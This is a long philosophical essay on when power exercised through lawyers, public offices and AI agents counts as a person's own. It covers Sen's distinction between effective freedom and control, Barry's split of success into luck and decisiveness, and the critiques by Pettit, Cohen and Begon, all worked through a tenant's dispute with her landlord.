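# Effective freedom and direct control: when power exercised through tools, representatives and AI is a person's own

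## What does it mean to hold power through someone or something else?

A person can do something themselves or have someone or something else do it for them. Clients hire lawyers, citizens elect representatives, and people now delegate tasks to AI systems. When the task succeeds, one can say that the person had the power to get the result, or that the lawyer, representative or AI system had the power and the person merely benefited. Which description is right depends on what power is, and philosophers and political scientists disagree about that.

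The *principal* is the person for whom someone or something else acts. The *delegate* is the person, institution or AI that does the acting. Economists usually call the delegate an "agent", but philosophers use that word for anyone who acts intentionally, and the software industry uses it for a type of AI product, so "delegate" is less ambiguous.

### Ana and her landlord

Ana rents a flat, and her landlord wants it back before the lease runs out. She has not decided whether she wants to stay or leave with compensation, but the landlord would agree to either if someone argued for it competently. Ana can argue the case herself, use a program that fills in the official forms from her answers, or hire a lawyer. She can also instruct an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and chooses the steps itself. This agent would write to the landlord, read the replies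 and make offers without checking with her. Or she can do nothing, because her city has a tenants' office that takes up disputes like hers without being asked.

Suppose that in all five versions she comes to prefer leaving, and leaves with three months' rent. Her part in the result would differ between versions, even though her bank statement would look the same.

| Arrangement | What Ana does | Who picks the arguments and offers | If she had wanted to stay |
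| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana alone | Everything | Ana | She argues for staying |
| Form-filling program | Answers questions, decides what to claim, files | Ana, in the program's wording | She enters a different claim |
| Lawyer | States her aim, signs the settlement | The lawyer | She gives the lawyer new instructions |
| AI agent | Types in a goal and some limits | The AI agent | She types in a different goal |
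| Tenants' office | Nothing | The office | It depends on whether the office takes any notice of what she wants |

*Direct control* means that a person's own choice determines what happens. Ana never has it over the settlement, since the landlord must agree too. She can have it over her own side of the dispute, but she has less of it further down the table. With the lawyer, she still decides whom to hire and what to aim for, but not how to open the negotiation or when to concede.

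An AI agent is useful because its user doesn't have to control each step. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton give the example of a driverless taxi in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025). They observe that the taxi would be useless to the public if riders had to specify every manoeuvre, and that it must sometimes avoid an accident faster than it could consult anyone. The rider chooses a destination and the taxi works out how to get there. Chai and Railton add that this autonomy reduces human control and oversight. Ana's night-time negotiator is only a small step from products already on sale. Meta, for example, had launched a personal AI agent called Muse by September 2026.

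### Power as an ability

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that a person's power is their present means to obtain some future apparent good. The contemporary philosopher Peter Morriss calls it a capacity to effect outcomes. Both describe *power-to*, the ability to bring something about. *Power-over* is the ability to get other people to act or to affect their choices. Its best-known definition comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes the long-running debate over whether either kind reduces to the other. Ana's question is primarily about power-to, because she wants a home or a sum of money, and directing a lawyer is at most a way to get it.

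A person can have an ability without using it. The social theorist Steven Lukes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls power "a potentiality that may never be actualized". A person can even have a power they do not want. John Stuart Mill deplored the authority that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it, because he could legally have imposed his will on her if he had wanted to.

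An ability can also depend on other people's help. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, analyses a person's social power with four variables: the social structure, the outcomes the person has the capacity to bring about, the people who assist, and the people whose resistance the person can overcome. Either group of people may be empty. In Ana's case, the landlord resists and the lawyer assists. When she argues alone, nobody assists. On this analysis, the lawyer's help doesn't mean Ana lacks power, since having help is an ordinary way of having power. The analysis doesn't specify what Ana must contribute for the capacity to count as hers rather than the lawyer's.

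### Having power, using it, and benefiting from someone else's

Exercising power takes more than helping to cause an outcome. Suppose a man takes out his wallet to give alms, and a thief who sees the wallet robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery, but nobody would say he exercised power in bringing it about. Abizadeh uses this case in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025) to motivate what he calls the welcome test: power is the capacity to obtain what one might want, so the outcome has to be one the person favours. The test can be applied after the event, by checking whether the person favoured what happened, or before it, by checking whether the outcome would come about if the person were to favour it. Only the second version shows whether somebody *has* a power.

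On the same account, actively *using* power also requires that the outcome come about through the person's intentional action, and that she act partly because she favours that outcome. Suppose Ana hires the lawyer on Monday and gives instructions on Thursday. If the lawyer would pursue whichever settlement she named, she has the power to get either one from Monday, and she uses that power on Thursday. The AI agent case also meets both conditions, because she acted when she typed the goal, and she typed it because she wanted the money.

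The connection between wanting and acting can be fairly loose. If the AI agent also gets her deposit back early, which she had not thought of, Abizadeh can still credit her with that result, provided she favours it and it falls under her broader wish not to lose money, which led her to instruct the agent. This matters for delegation because a principal who had to intend every detail could hardly delegate anything.

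A person can even exercise power without causing the result. Abizadeh imagines a farmer who owns a rainmaking machine and plans to switch it on if the day stays dry. It rains naturally, so she leaves the machine off. But she had made sure that it would rain either way, and on Abizadeh's view she exercised power by acting on that conditional plan. Ana would be in the same position if she knew the tenants' office was at work and had decided to call a lawyer if it failed.

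In another version of the case, Ana lacks this resolve. She does not know that the office exists, but she opens an envelope and finds a settlement in it. The political theorist Brian Barry would deny that this shows she has power. He distinguished people who do well by exercising power from "passive beneficiaries of the activities of others", and Ana did nothing to bring about the settlement.

Abizadeh thinks this line excludes too much. His counterexample is a mafia godfather whose henchmen know his aims so well that they carry out his wishes before he voices them. They murder a police officer who is building a case against him, though he has never heard of the officer. It would be odd to call him less powerful than a gangster who has to give orders. One might reply that the godfather does act, through the revenge he would take on disloyal men, but Abizadeh also describes an old, bedridden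 godfather who can no longer punish anyone and whose men go on serving him because they cannot imagine another life. What happens still varies with what the old man wants. Abizadeh calls this *elicitory* power, in which a person gets welcome outcomes because of who they are or the position they hold, not through anything they intentionally do.

You hold power through someone or something else only if what they do depends on what you want, so good fortune alone doesn't count. If a neighbour happens to splash water on your parched plants, you benefit but don't exercise power through the neighbour. The same is true of a clean-water system that will run for your whole life without maintenance. It meets your wish for water every day, but it would still deliver water if you came to prefer kombucha.

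The phrase "the tenants' office" covers two different institutions. One has a fixed policy of winning compensation for every tenant whose landlord wants them out. Ana wants compensation, so she gets what she wants, but the office would have arranged a buyout even if she had wanted to stay. In that respect it is like her water system. The other office uses a tenant's letters and complaints to find out what that tenant wants, and fights for it. On Abizadeh's account, Ana has power through this second office even while she sleeps, because of her position as a tenant under the city's rules. He says much the same of laws that provide basic health care to anyone in need. That seems right only if the care depends on what the patient wants. A service that treated everyone identically, whether or not they wanted treatment, would be closer to the water system.

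In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, the philosopher Pablo Gilabert does not go so far. He holds that a person has power with respect to an outcome to the extent that they can *voluntarily determine* whether it occurs. This definition covers power over things as well as people, so it applies to both the form-filling program and the lawyer. It also allows for degrees, so Ana can have more power with a good lawyer than with a bad one. The outcome can include the process that leads to it. If Ana wants to have stood up to her landlord in person, only arguing the case herself will bring that about, however much money the other arrangements produce. But the attentive office, acting while she sleeps, gives her no power in Gilabert's sense unless she could voluntarily do something to direct or stop it.

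Gilabert restricts the concept of power because he thinks it should help people work out what difference they can make and what they ought to do. Abizadeh's objection relies heavily on blame. He points out that we resent people for contempt or indifference they never chose to feel, so responsibility does not require voluntary action, and power need not either. That reply has some force in the godfather's case but little bearing on Ana's, since nobody is trying to blame her. Morriss's list of the concept's uses may explain the disagreement better. People ask about power to find out how to get things done, to assign responsibility, and to judge social arrangements. When Ana plans for next year, she needs to know what she can do, and an office she has never heard of doesn't help her plan. Someone comparing housing systems wants to know whether tenants' wishes affect what happens, and for that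 purpose the office's attention to those wishes matters a great deal.

### What would make the power hers

Several conditions might make a delegate's power Ana's own:

- The power is hers if she makes the choices.
- It is hers if the outcome follows her preference, whoever does the choosing, which is roughly what the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls effective freedom as distinct from control.
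- It is hers only if nobody can withdraw it at will.
- It is hers if she can take it back, by dismissing the lawyer, say, or stopping the AI agent halfway.
- It is hers if she authorized the delegate, so that its acts count as her own.
- It is hers if the delegate is part of her, as a much-used tool might be.

One of these can hold without the others. The attentive tenants' office follows Ana's preference, but she never authorized it and perhaps cannot stop it. The AI agent acts on her authority, but the company that runs it may be able to switch it off. Authorization and revocation are already engineering questions too. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) describe the human as still the principal, while software increasingly exercises the authority. They want anyone who deals with an AI agent to be able to establish who authorized it, what it is authorized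 to do, for how long, and whether that permission can be revoked.

### The same facts as a gain or a loss

Researchers who study how AI affects people's power also have to pick a condition, though they often don't describe it that way, and what they report can depend on which one they pick.

For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore during 2025. The participants most often described feeling more able to shape their own lives. A woman in Singapore used AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings, and credited it with her higher pay and her male colleagues' new respect for her. A father said he could now judge the clinicians treating his autistic son and no longer felt out of control.

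*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for the opposite, disempowerment, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. One pattern also involved people sending messages that an AI wrote. Users asked for word-for-word scripts in their romantic lives, seemed to send them unchanged, and came back for more. Some later expressed regret, with phrases like "it wasn't me". Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for disempowerment, but users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to exchanges with moderate or severe potential.

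Charmaine's emails and the romantic scripts differ in what was at stake, and the two studies also measure different things. Beacock and colleagues record how capable people feel. They warn that the feeling may be illusory or may not last, and their sample is small and made up of keen early users of chatbots, not of agents that act alone. Sharma and colleagues ask whether a person's beliefs are accurate, whether their value judgments are authentic, and whether their actions, including those taken on their behalf, fit their values. Their measure is explicitly about outcomes and not capacities, so a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but has GPS does not count as disempowered. Someone who has an AI draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest does count as disempowered if the draft misstates their view, even though they could have written a faithful comment themselves.

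A third standard is what a person can still do alone, and by that standard the sailor might well have lost something. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats delegation as harmful when it erodes this ability, and cites randomized trials by Liu and colleagues. In one, people who had practised fraction problems with an AI assistant solved 57 percent of the test problems after the assistant was removed, compared with 73 percent for people who never had one. *Self++* (2026), a proposal for how people and AI might work together in extended reality, instead treats delegation as strengthening autonomy. It regards the AI worker as an "operational extension of the user's chosen policy", provided the user can see what it is doing and can override or pause it at any time.

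Suppose Ana types one line to the AI agent, goes to bed, and wakes to the settlement she wanted. She feels more capable than she did the day before, the settlement fits her values, and she could have stopped the agent at any point. But if she relies on the agent often enough, she may forget how to write a letter to a landlord. A researcher could record this as a gain or a loss of power for Ana, and either would be consistent with the facts.

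The choice of measure could also be built into AI systems. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes giving AI systems the aim of preserving human power, which it measures by people's capability to bring about whatever conditions they might desire. An AI that handles all of Ana's disputes achieves this aim if her capability includes what the AI would do at her request. If her capability includes only what she could do without the AI, the same AI may be failing, and would do better to leave some of the letters to her.

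## What is Sen's difference between effective freedom and control?

Amartya Sen held that a person's capability can include what other people would do for her. He thought someone can be free, and even powerful, in a matter that others decide and carry out, as long as they act that way because she would have chosen it. Sen called this *indirect liberty* in his early papers, and later *effective power* and *effective freedom*. He contrasted it with *control*, which a person has when she makes the choices and carries them out herself.

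### The liberal paradox

Sen came to the distinction through social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking for society. In 1970 he proved that no method can always produce a consistent ranking while meeting three demands: it must work whatever people prefer, it must rank one state of society above another if everybody prefers it, and it must make at least two people "decisive" about something in their personal sphere. Sen's example of a personal matter, which the philosopher Isaac Levi quotes in *Liberty and welfare* (2010), is whether one's own walls are pink or white when nothing else changes.

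The conflict can also arise over the colour of walls. Suppose two neighbours each like pink for their own house but care far more about not having to look at pink next door. If each decides the colour of their own walls, both houses end up pink, even though both neighbours would rather have two white houses. A ranking that puts the two pink houses first, because it respects each person's say over their own walls, therefore can't also respect the preference both neighbours share for two white ones.

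Much of the argument that followed was about the word "decisive". Pettit (2001) distinguishes two readings of it in *Capability and Freedom*. On the narrow reading, I am decisive between two options only if I can choose between them. On the broad reading, I am also decisive if someone else chooses and what I would have chosen determines what they pick. If a decorator who knows my taste paints my walls pink while I am abroad, I am decisive on the broad reading but not on the narrow one. Critics such as Robert Nozick understood liberty narrowly, as a person's freedom to determine certain features of the world.

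Sen answered that his theorem holds on both readings. He also granted that social choice theory requires only the broad one, since it compares what happens with what the person would have chosen, regardless of who made the choice. In "Liberty and Social Choice" (1983), Sen argued that this approach gets something right about liberty, though one could see it as a flaw in the theory.

### The patient and the police

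Sen's main example was an unconscious patient. Her doctors believe a treatment would improve her chances of recovery, but they don't give it because they know she would refuse it. Sen thought that this serves her liberty, even though she can't choose anything. He used the case to distinguish having one's preferences followed from making a choice. It also separates liberty from welfare, because the doctors expect her to do worse without the treatment.

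The other example was meant to show that indirect liberty is common in everyday life. "Police action in preventing crime in the streets may serve my liberty well", Sen wrote, because he did not want to be mugged, even though the police exercised the control. He concluded that it is inadequate to see liberty "exclusively in terms of who is exercising control".

The two examples differ because the doctors respond to what a particular patient wants, while the police have probably never heard of Sen and would patrol his street whatever he thought.

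### "And because of it"

Sen gave a fuller definition in his 1984 Dewey Lectures, published the next year (Sen (1985), *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*). *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, by the development economist Alkire (2008), quotes the central passage. Effective power is the power to achieve chosen results. A person can have it however the choices are made and carried out, provided that whoever acts does so "in line with what we would have chosen and because of it". Control is the ability to make the choices and direct the procedures, whether or not the person gets the result.

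By these definitions, a person can have either without the other. A man who insists on defending himself in court and does it badly has plenty of control but little effective power, while the unconscious patient has effective power but no control.

The last four words of the condition rule out coincidence. Suppose the hospital has run out of the drug that the patient would have refused. She doesn't get it, which is what she would have chosen, but only by luck. If the doctors have the drug and hold it back because of a card they found in her purse, she has effective power over her treatment.

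Pettit points out that the hypothetical choice the doctors consult has to express the patient's own actual dispositions. If they asked only what a sensible patient would want, and this patient was not sensible in their sense, they would be following somebody else's preference.

Sen added that only groups can have some kinds of effective power. In his words, "many liberties are not separately exercisable", so one may have to ask what all or nearly all members of the group would have chosen. Neighbours in a town breathe the same air, for example, so if one resident controlled it, the others would have to breathe whatever that person chose. Individual control over such things is therefore either impossible or a form of rule over the neighbours. The residents can still have effective power together if the air is clean because they want it to be.

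### Malaria and famine

Sen discusses the distinction in a section of *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) called "Control and Effective Freedom". He writes that it is "often very hard, if not impossible" to give each person all the levers of control over her own life, a line quoted in Begon's *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (2015). The best-known example from this part of his work is freedom from malaria. A person living where the authorities have eliminated the disease did not drain the swamps herself and may have had no say in the decision, but she can now live in a way that she would choose and could not before. If only control counted as freedom, the campaign would not have made her any freer, and might even have made her less free by removing the option of catching malaria.

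Sen had already collected evidence on how much public action of this kind can do. Sen (1987) pointed out in *Freedom of Choice* that in 1984 income per head in South Africa was about seven times that in Sri Lanka or China, but life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa, 70 in Sri Lanka and 69 in China. In the 1940s, Sri Lanka greatly expanded its medical services, partly to fight malaria, and began to distribute free or subsidised food. Its death rate fell from 20.6 to 12.6 per thousand between 1940 and 1950.

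Sen described these as gains in freedom, though he acknowledged that life expectancy measures what people achieve, not what they are free to achieve. He still thought it was a fair guide, because nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to. This is reasonable evidence that people were getting what they would have chosen, but not that their governments acted *because* they would have chosen it.

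Sen's comparison of famines in the same lecture comes closer to showing that. India had had no famine since independence in 1947, although it had less food per head than Ethiopia, Sudan and other countries that had recently suffered famines. When crops failed, Indian governments stepped in early, often by offering public jobs for cash wages so that people could buy food. They had reason to act quickly, because newspapers reported starvation, opposition parties took up the reports, and a government that ignored them could expect to lose votes at the next election. In China, the state-controlled press stayed docile through the famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people.

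In ordinary years China did much better. Sen calculated that India would have had 3.3 million fewer deaths in 1981 with China's death rates. He concluded that several kinds of freedom matter and that some support others. The comparison also bears on his definition of effective power. Chinese health care gave people the long lives they wanted, while in India the government acted against famine partly because people did not want to starve. No single Indian labourer controlled the relief works, but labourers, readers and voters together had some effective power over whether there was a famine. They had much less power over everyday hunger. Sen noted that the Indian press and opposition had put little effective pressure on governments to end chronic undernourishment.

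### Why Sen kept control as a separate value

Sen thought control still mattered alongside effective freedom. In later work he distinguished the *opportunity aspect* of freedom, which is about what a person can actually achieve, from the *process aspect*, which is about how it comes about, including whether she chose for herself and whether others intruded or obstructed her. A person can gain on one and lose on the other. For example, she might take over running her own affairs and become less able to get what she values, or insist on speaking for herself at a meeting although she knows that a friend would put her case better.

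The two pairs of terms don't match exactly. The opportunity aspect covers what a person can achieve, however it comes about, while effective freedom requires that the result come about because of her preference. Neither requires her to control the process directly.

Choosing can be valuable in itself, as Sen illustrates with fasting. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but the one who fasts could eat. If somebody locks her larder, she eats no less than before, but she can no longer fast because she has no food to give up. As Sen put it, "Doing x and choosing to do x are, in general, not equivalent". Even a perfect delegate, who brought about everything a principal would have chosen, could not make it true that she had chosen it herself.

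People also find out what they want by choosing. Sen counted the freedom to examine and revise one's preferences as part of the process aspect of freedom. Effective freedom requires a person to have preferences that others can follow, and people who leave every decision to others may get less practice at forming them.

Still, Sen did not think that more control is always better. He accepted that extra choices can confuse people and make their lives worse, and that a person may reasonably prefer fewer. Some people let others decide because they trust them to respect their preferences. The food-policy institute IFPRI's *New working paper when is there power in not deciding* (2025) treats this as a form of effective power. Sen gave no fixed rule for weighing effective freedom against control, and thought their relative importance would vary with the choice and its context. For example, few people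 would want to supervise the chlorination of their tap water, but many would object if a well-informed relative chose their spouse.

### Cohen's two objections

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made two complaints about Sen's account that seem to conflict. In 1993 he argued that Sen's ideal was too "athletic". Sen wanted to judge how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Cohen objected that food nourishes babies, who exercise no ability in getting it, and that adults can get nourishment from a drip or health from sunshine without doing anything. He thought that Sen "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being". Pettit compares the ideal Cohen had in mind to a holiday of early rising, hard walks and brisk swims, with no lounging.

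Cohen's other complaint was that Sen counts the mere satisfaction of a preference as freedom. Cohen (1994) made it in *Amartya Sen’s Unequal World*, a review of the book that contains the section on effective freedom. He distinguished two things of value when I exercise freedom successfully, that the world conforms to my will and that I am the one who makes it conform. He agreed that the second sometimes matters little, but argued that a person who lives free of malaria because of a public campaign has only the first, which Sen should call a benefit and not a freedom. He wrote that there are "many benefits I get which I do not literally succeed in getting".

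Olsaretti (2005) presents the two complaints as a dilemma. If freedom requires activity, Sen's view of well-being is implausibly strenuous. If it doesn't, he uses the word "freedom" too broadly.

In 1993 Sen replied to Cohen's charge of athleticism. He wrote that "Athleticism was never intended" and suggested that words like "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. He argued that active choice is one part of living freely, but that other people's choices and public policy can also greatly enlarge what a person can achieve. The reply is convincing as an account of what Sen meant, since he had been writing about patients and policemen for ten years by then. But it does not answer the complaint about stretching the word, and may strengthen that complaint.

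Some of Sen's own wording invites that complaint, although his Dewey Lectures do distinguish the patient who was saved from an unwanted drug by an empty shelf from the one whose doctors read her card. In an essay for The New York Review of Books, he described positive freedom as what a person can achieve, everything considered, and said that this view is not much concerned with the causes behind it. If causes don't matter, it's hard to see why the first patient is any less free than the second.

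Pettit's defence of Sen relies on that stricter condition. On his reading, freedom requires *decisive preference*, meaning that a person's preference determines the outcome, whether or not she performs any act of choice. She must get what she prefers because she prefers it, not just routinely, so that she would have got the other option if she had preferred that one. Pettit adds that this must not depend on anyone's favour. Decisive preference avoids both sides of the dilemma because it requires no athletics and excludes coincidence. It doesn't show that all of Sen's examples meet the standard, and Pettit says he is not trying to defend Sen against the accusation that some of them fail.

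Begon rejects effective freedom, which she describes as the world coincidentally conforming to one's will. But she accepts decisive preference, and agrees that the unconscious patient is free if the doctors act on her wishes. Sen's 1985 definition already excluded coincidence, so she is closer to him on this point than she suggests. Their real difference is over how much control governments should give people. She argues that a person can be happy for the world to match her wishes by luck without accepting a government that meets them by luck. Enforced sterilisation, for example, is wrong partly because some people can't have children they wanted, but more importantly because it overrides people's own judgment about their lives. By the same reasoning, a woman who never wanted children would have a complaint against officials who sterilised her without asking.

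### Does the police example survive?

Pettit thinks that Sen's example of police keeping the streets safe does involve control by citizens. He assumes that citizens in general share Sen's wish for safe streets, and that the police prevent street crime because citizens want them to. If the police stopped, citizens would force them to start again. Pettit calls this *virtual control*, which a person has when they don't intervene while things go as they prefer, but would intervene otherwise. In *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009), he treats the distinction between active and virtual control as independent of the one between direct and indirect control.

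He also describes what could keep officials in line. They may fear the public's reaction, or give way to campaigners who speak for the public with its acquiescence. The rules may also expose them to the harsh effects of their own laws. If none of this holds and the police face no consequences, residents who have a quiet street are lucky.

Even with accountable police, though, Pettit's argument ties one citizen's preference to everyone's. Suppose Sen alone no longer wants patrols on his street. The patrols continue, though they would presumably stop if nearly all his fellow citizens changed their minds. So the citizens together have effective power over policing, as the Dewey Lectures allow, and Sen has it only as one of them.

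By deterring robbers, the police protect each citizen's direct control over his own belongings. Robbery means taking things from people against their will. If Sen wants to give his wallet to a stranger, the police will let him, so they leave it up to him who gets his money. The example therefore supports Sen's claim that the police serve his liberty, but it doesn't show that he has *indirect* liberty as an individual. The unconscious patient is a much better example of that.

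Malaria is a harder case because a public campaign to remove mosquitoes from a district removes them for everybody, including anyone who objected. Begon points out that individuals still have some choice, since people in malarial areas can sometimes get nets and drugs, and people elsewhere can travel. But nobody can choose individually whether their own district has the disease. She concludes that the affected group should decide together, and that a government should not impose even the eradication of malaria without consulting residents.

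Many readers will find that too strict, and one can accept Begon's account of freedom without it. A campaign that nobody asked for still saves lives. It also gives people new abilities, because someone who is not ill can work, study and travel, and Begon herself thinks governments have reason to promote freedom from disease for this purpose. But the residents don't exercise their own power through such a campaign, though they would if they had demanded it and could have stopped it.

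### Ana's lawyer and the tenants' office

With her lawyer, Ana controls the aim and the signature, but not the letters and offers. She also has effective freedom over whether the lawyer argues for staying or leaving, because the lawyer argues for whichever she requests. She doesn't need a view on how to phrase the opening letter, as long as she has a preference about the result and the lawyer chooses the wording to serve it.

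Suppose Ana had instead hired a lawyer who pushes every tenant towards a buyout because those cases close quickly. She wants a buyout and gets one on the same terms. She could have refused to sign, so the result isn't pure luck. But the lawyer would have pushed for the same deal if she had wanted to stay, so her preference did not shape the negotiation. On Sen's definition, she had less effective freedom with this lawyer than with the first, but the same amount of control.

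When the attentive tenants' office learns from the tenant's letters what she wants and fights for it, she has effective freedom but no control, like the doctors' patient. The office that wins compensation for every tenant gives her no effective freedom as an individual, because it would do the same whatever she wanted. The city's tenants might still have effective freedom as a group, if the council adopted the policy because nearly all of them wanted compensation and would drop it if they changed their minds. A neighbour who wants to keep his flat would then share in the group's power but lose his home because of how the group uses that power.

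Unlike the doctors, even the attentive office has no clear preference to follow if it settles the case in the first week, because Ana has not yet decided whether to stay or leave. It might infer from complaints about damp in her letters that she wants to leave. A lawyer would have to ask her, and in working out an answer she might find that she wants to stay.

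## When is getting what you want power, and when is it luck?

If most tenants want compensation and the office wins it for everyone, most of them get what they want, whether or not they write a letter. Brian Barry's "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980) proposed a way to separate success that people owe to their own efforts from success that would have come anyway.

### Barry's formula

Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote Barry's definitions. *Luck* is "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and *decisiveness* is how much that probability rises if you do try. Added together, they give *success*, the chance that someone who tries gets what they want:

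success = luck + decisiveness

If Ana's landlord would let her stay with probability 0.6 anyway, and arguing raises this to 0.7, her success is 0.7, of which 0.6 is luck and 0.1 is decisiveness. Luck in this sense need not involve chance, since a person who is certain to get what she wants without doing anything has a luck of 1.

Barry thought that someone has more power the more opposition she could overcome. He did not equate power with decisiveness, because decisiveness depends on what other people happen to want. A tenant whose landlord is happy to keep her has no decisiveness, however good her lawyer is, but the lawyer still adds to her power because the landlord might change his mind. Barry applied the same reasoning to countries: if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier, but not more powerful.

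Voting theorists use a different test. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) counts a voter as decisive if she gets the result she voted for and would have reversed it by switching her vote. The rest of her success is luck. Suppose a committee of three decides by majority, and each member independently is equally likely to vote either way. A member gets the result she voted for three times in four. In half of all votes, the other two disagree and she is decisive. In another quarter, they both agree with her, so her success is luck.

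Barry instead defines luck as how often she would get her way if she stayed at home. If a coin toss breaks ties, that is half the time, so the same 0.75 is 0.5 luck and 0.25 decisiveness. Comparing her vote with the opposite vote gives her more credit than comparing it with no vote. The choice of comparison can matter even more with delegates.

### People who are lucky all the time

Barry's kind of luck can last for decades. In *Rational Choice and Political Power*, the political scientist Keith Dowding argued that many groups thought to be powerful are merely lucky, because of how society is organised. He calls this *systematic luck*. In an interview with Zan Boag for *New Philosopher* magazine, he traced the idea to British farmers after the Second World War. They made up only about 2 percent of voters and were not concentrated in marginal constituencies, but Conservative and Labour governments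 both often did what farmers wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important, so governments had their own reasons to support it.

Steven Lukes objected that chance alone can't explain why outcomes so regularly match some people's interests. Dowding replied that luck is not only chance. He thinks most people would call someone who wins a million dollars at odds of 1,000 to 1 luckier than someone who wins a thousand dollars at 10 million to 1.

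They also disagree about whether people can exercise power without doing anything in particular. Dowding says that finance capitalists rarely need to phone anyone, because society already runs as they want it to. Politicians avoid measures hostile to business, partly because they fear what business might do. Lukes and Haglund answer that capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their normal business, since a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how capitalists behave.

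Barry sided with them against Dowding. In *Capitalists rule ok?*, he argued that the usual arguments that owners of capital have no power over governments would equally show that voters have none over governments and consumers none over producers. In *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003), he added that we can avoid concluding that capitalists collectively have power over government only by putting arbitrary limits on the concept of power.

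The farmers and the capitalists may be different cases. If farmers had lost interest in subsidies, a government worried about food supplies would still have had reason to pay them, so the farmers and the government may just have happened to want the same thing. But if owners of capital stopped minding high taxes, politicians would have less reason to keep taxes low, so what the capitalists want affects the policy. Dowding's own test is whether a group could respond if somebody challenged its interests. He thinks the distinction matters for reform, because a privilege that people actively maintain needs a different remedy from one that continues without their help.

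### The prisoner who likes prison

Part of having a decisive preference is that a person would get whichever option she preferred. Pettit calls this *content-independence*, and we can test for it by asking what would have happened if she had wanted something else.

Pettit's main argument for this condition draws on Isaiah Berlin. Suppose a prisoner wants to leave but will stay locked up whatever he wants. If freedom only meant getting what one prefers, he could become free by learning to prefer his cell. But the walls and guards would be unchanged, so it is hard to believe he would have gained any freedom. He might well be happier, and by Barry's definition he would be luckier.

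Pettit concedes that in ordinary speech we might say a contented prisoner stays "freely", but he thinks this doesn't deserve to be called freedom because it depends too much on what the prisoner happens to want. He also notes that Sen accepts content-independence and rejects the standard assumption in consumer theory that people lose nothing when every option except their favourite disappears. Content-independence can come in degrees, since one of two options may be easier to get than the other.

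### Three delegates

Now suppose that Ana will want to stay in her flat with probability 0.9 and to leave with compensation with probability 0.1. The landlord will accept either, and three delegates are available:

- The first always secures that she stays, whatever she tells it.
- The second follows her instruction with probability 0.8 and otherwise secures the opposite. If she gives no instruction, it flips a coin.
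- The third reads her preference perfectly and acts on it, so she never needs to tell it anything.

| Delegate | Success | Luck | Decisiveness | Chance she stays if she wants to stay | Chance she stays if she wants to leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns show how far the outcome depends on what Ana wants. They are identical for the first delegate, so her wishes make no difference to the outcome, as in the prisoner's case.

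Even so, Ana gets what she wants more often from the first delegate than from the second. If she had to choose one today and cared only about the result, she should choose the one that ignores her. The second would become the better choice if the probability that she wants to stay fell below 0.8. It would also be better if she decided to leave, because it would still succeed four times in five, while the first would be certain to fail.

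An average can hide this kind of difference, so *Success versus decisiveness* also calculates success separately for people who vote yes and people who vote no. In a committee of three that can act only unanimously, with each member equally likely to vote either way, a member who votes no always gets her way, while one who votes yes gets it only a quarter of the time. The chance of being decisive is a quarter in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the rule favours opponents. The paper also proves that a simple linear formula can convert success into decisiveness under every voting rule only if every combination of votes is equally likely. What people want from their delegates rarely meets that condition. Most tenants may want the same thing, for example, and a delegate that always provides it can satisfy most of them without listening to anyone.

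### Wishes that nobody had to express

Barry and Sen disagree about the third delegate. Ana's instructions add nothing to her chance of success, so by Barry's measure her decisiveness is 0 and all her success is luck. By Sen's definition she has full effective freedom, because her preference determines what the delegate does. The voting theorists' test agrees with Sen's definition if we treat her preference as her vote, since switching it would always switch the outcome.

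An AI agent that anticipated its user's wishes perfectly would be a delegate of this kind. If it settled Ana's dispute before she typed anything, Barry would call her lucky, and Sen would say she had effective freedom without control.

Barry's zero for decisiveness does not necessarily mean that Ana has no power, because she might have power she isn't using. Suppose one AI agent guesses what she wants but would also obey a typed instruction, while another guesses equally well but accepts no instructions. As long as both guess correctly, she gets the same results from each. If they began to guess wrong, she could correct only the first.

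Whether Ana's decisiveness is zero also depends on when we start counting. Suppose she would have got her way in the dispute with probability 0.4 without an AI agent, and she raised this to 1 by finding one and setting it up. Her effort then added 0.6 to the probability, although she had no decisiveness once the agent was running. If a tenants' office takes up her case unasked, she makes no such effort.

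One could also reply to Barry that a wish can cause things before anyone puts it into words, depending on how the delegate learns of it. Suppose Ana wants to move, so she searches for flats near her sister. The AI agent sees the searches and asks the landlord for compensation. Her wish caused the searches, which led to the request, so the wish brought about the result just as an instruction would have.

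Another AI agent might know only that Ana has a two-hour commute, and that tenants with long commutes usually want to leave. It also asks for compensation, and she is pleased. But the commute caused both her wish and the request, and the wish did not cause the request. If she fell in love with her neighbourhood and decided to put up with the commute, this agent would still ask for compensation.

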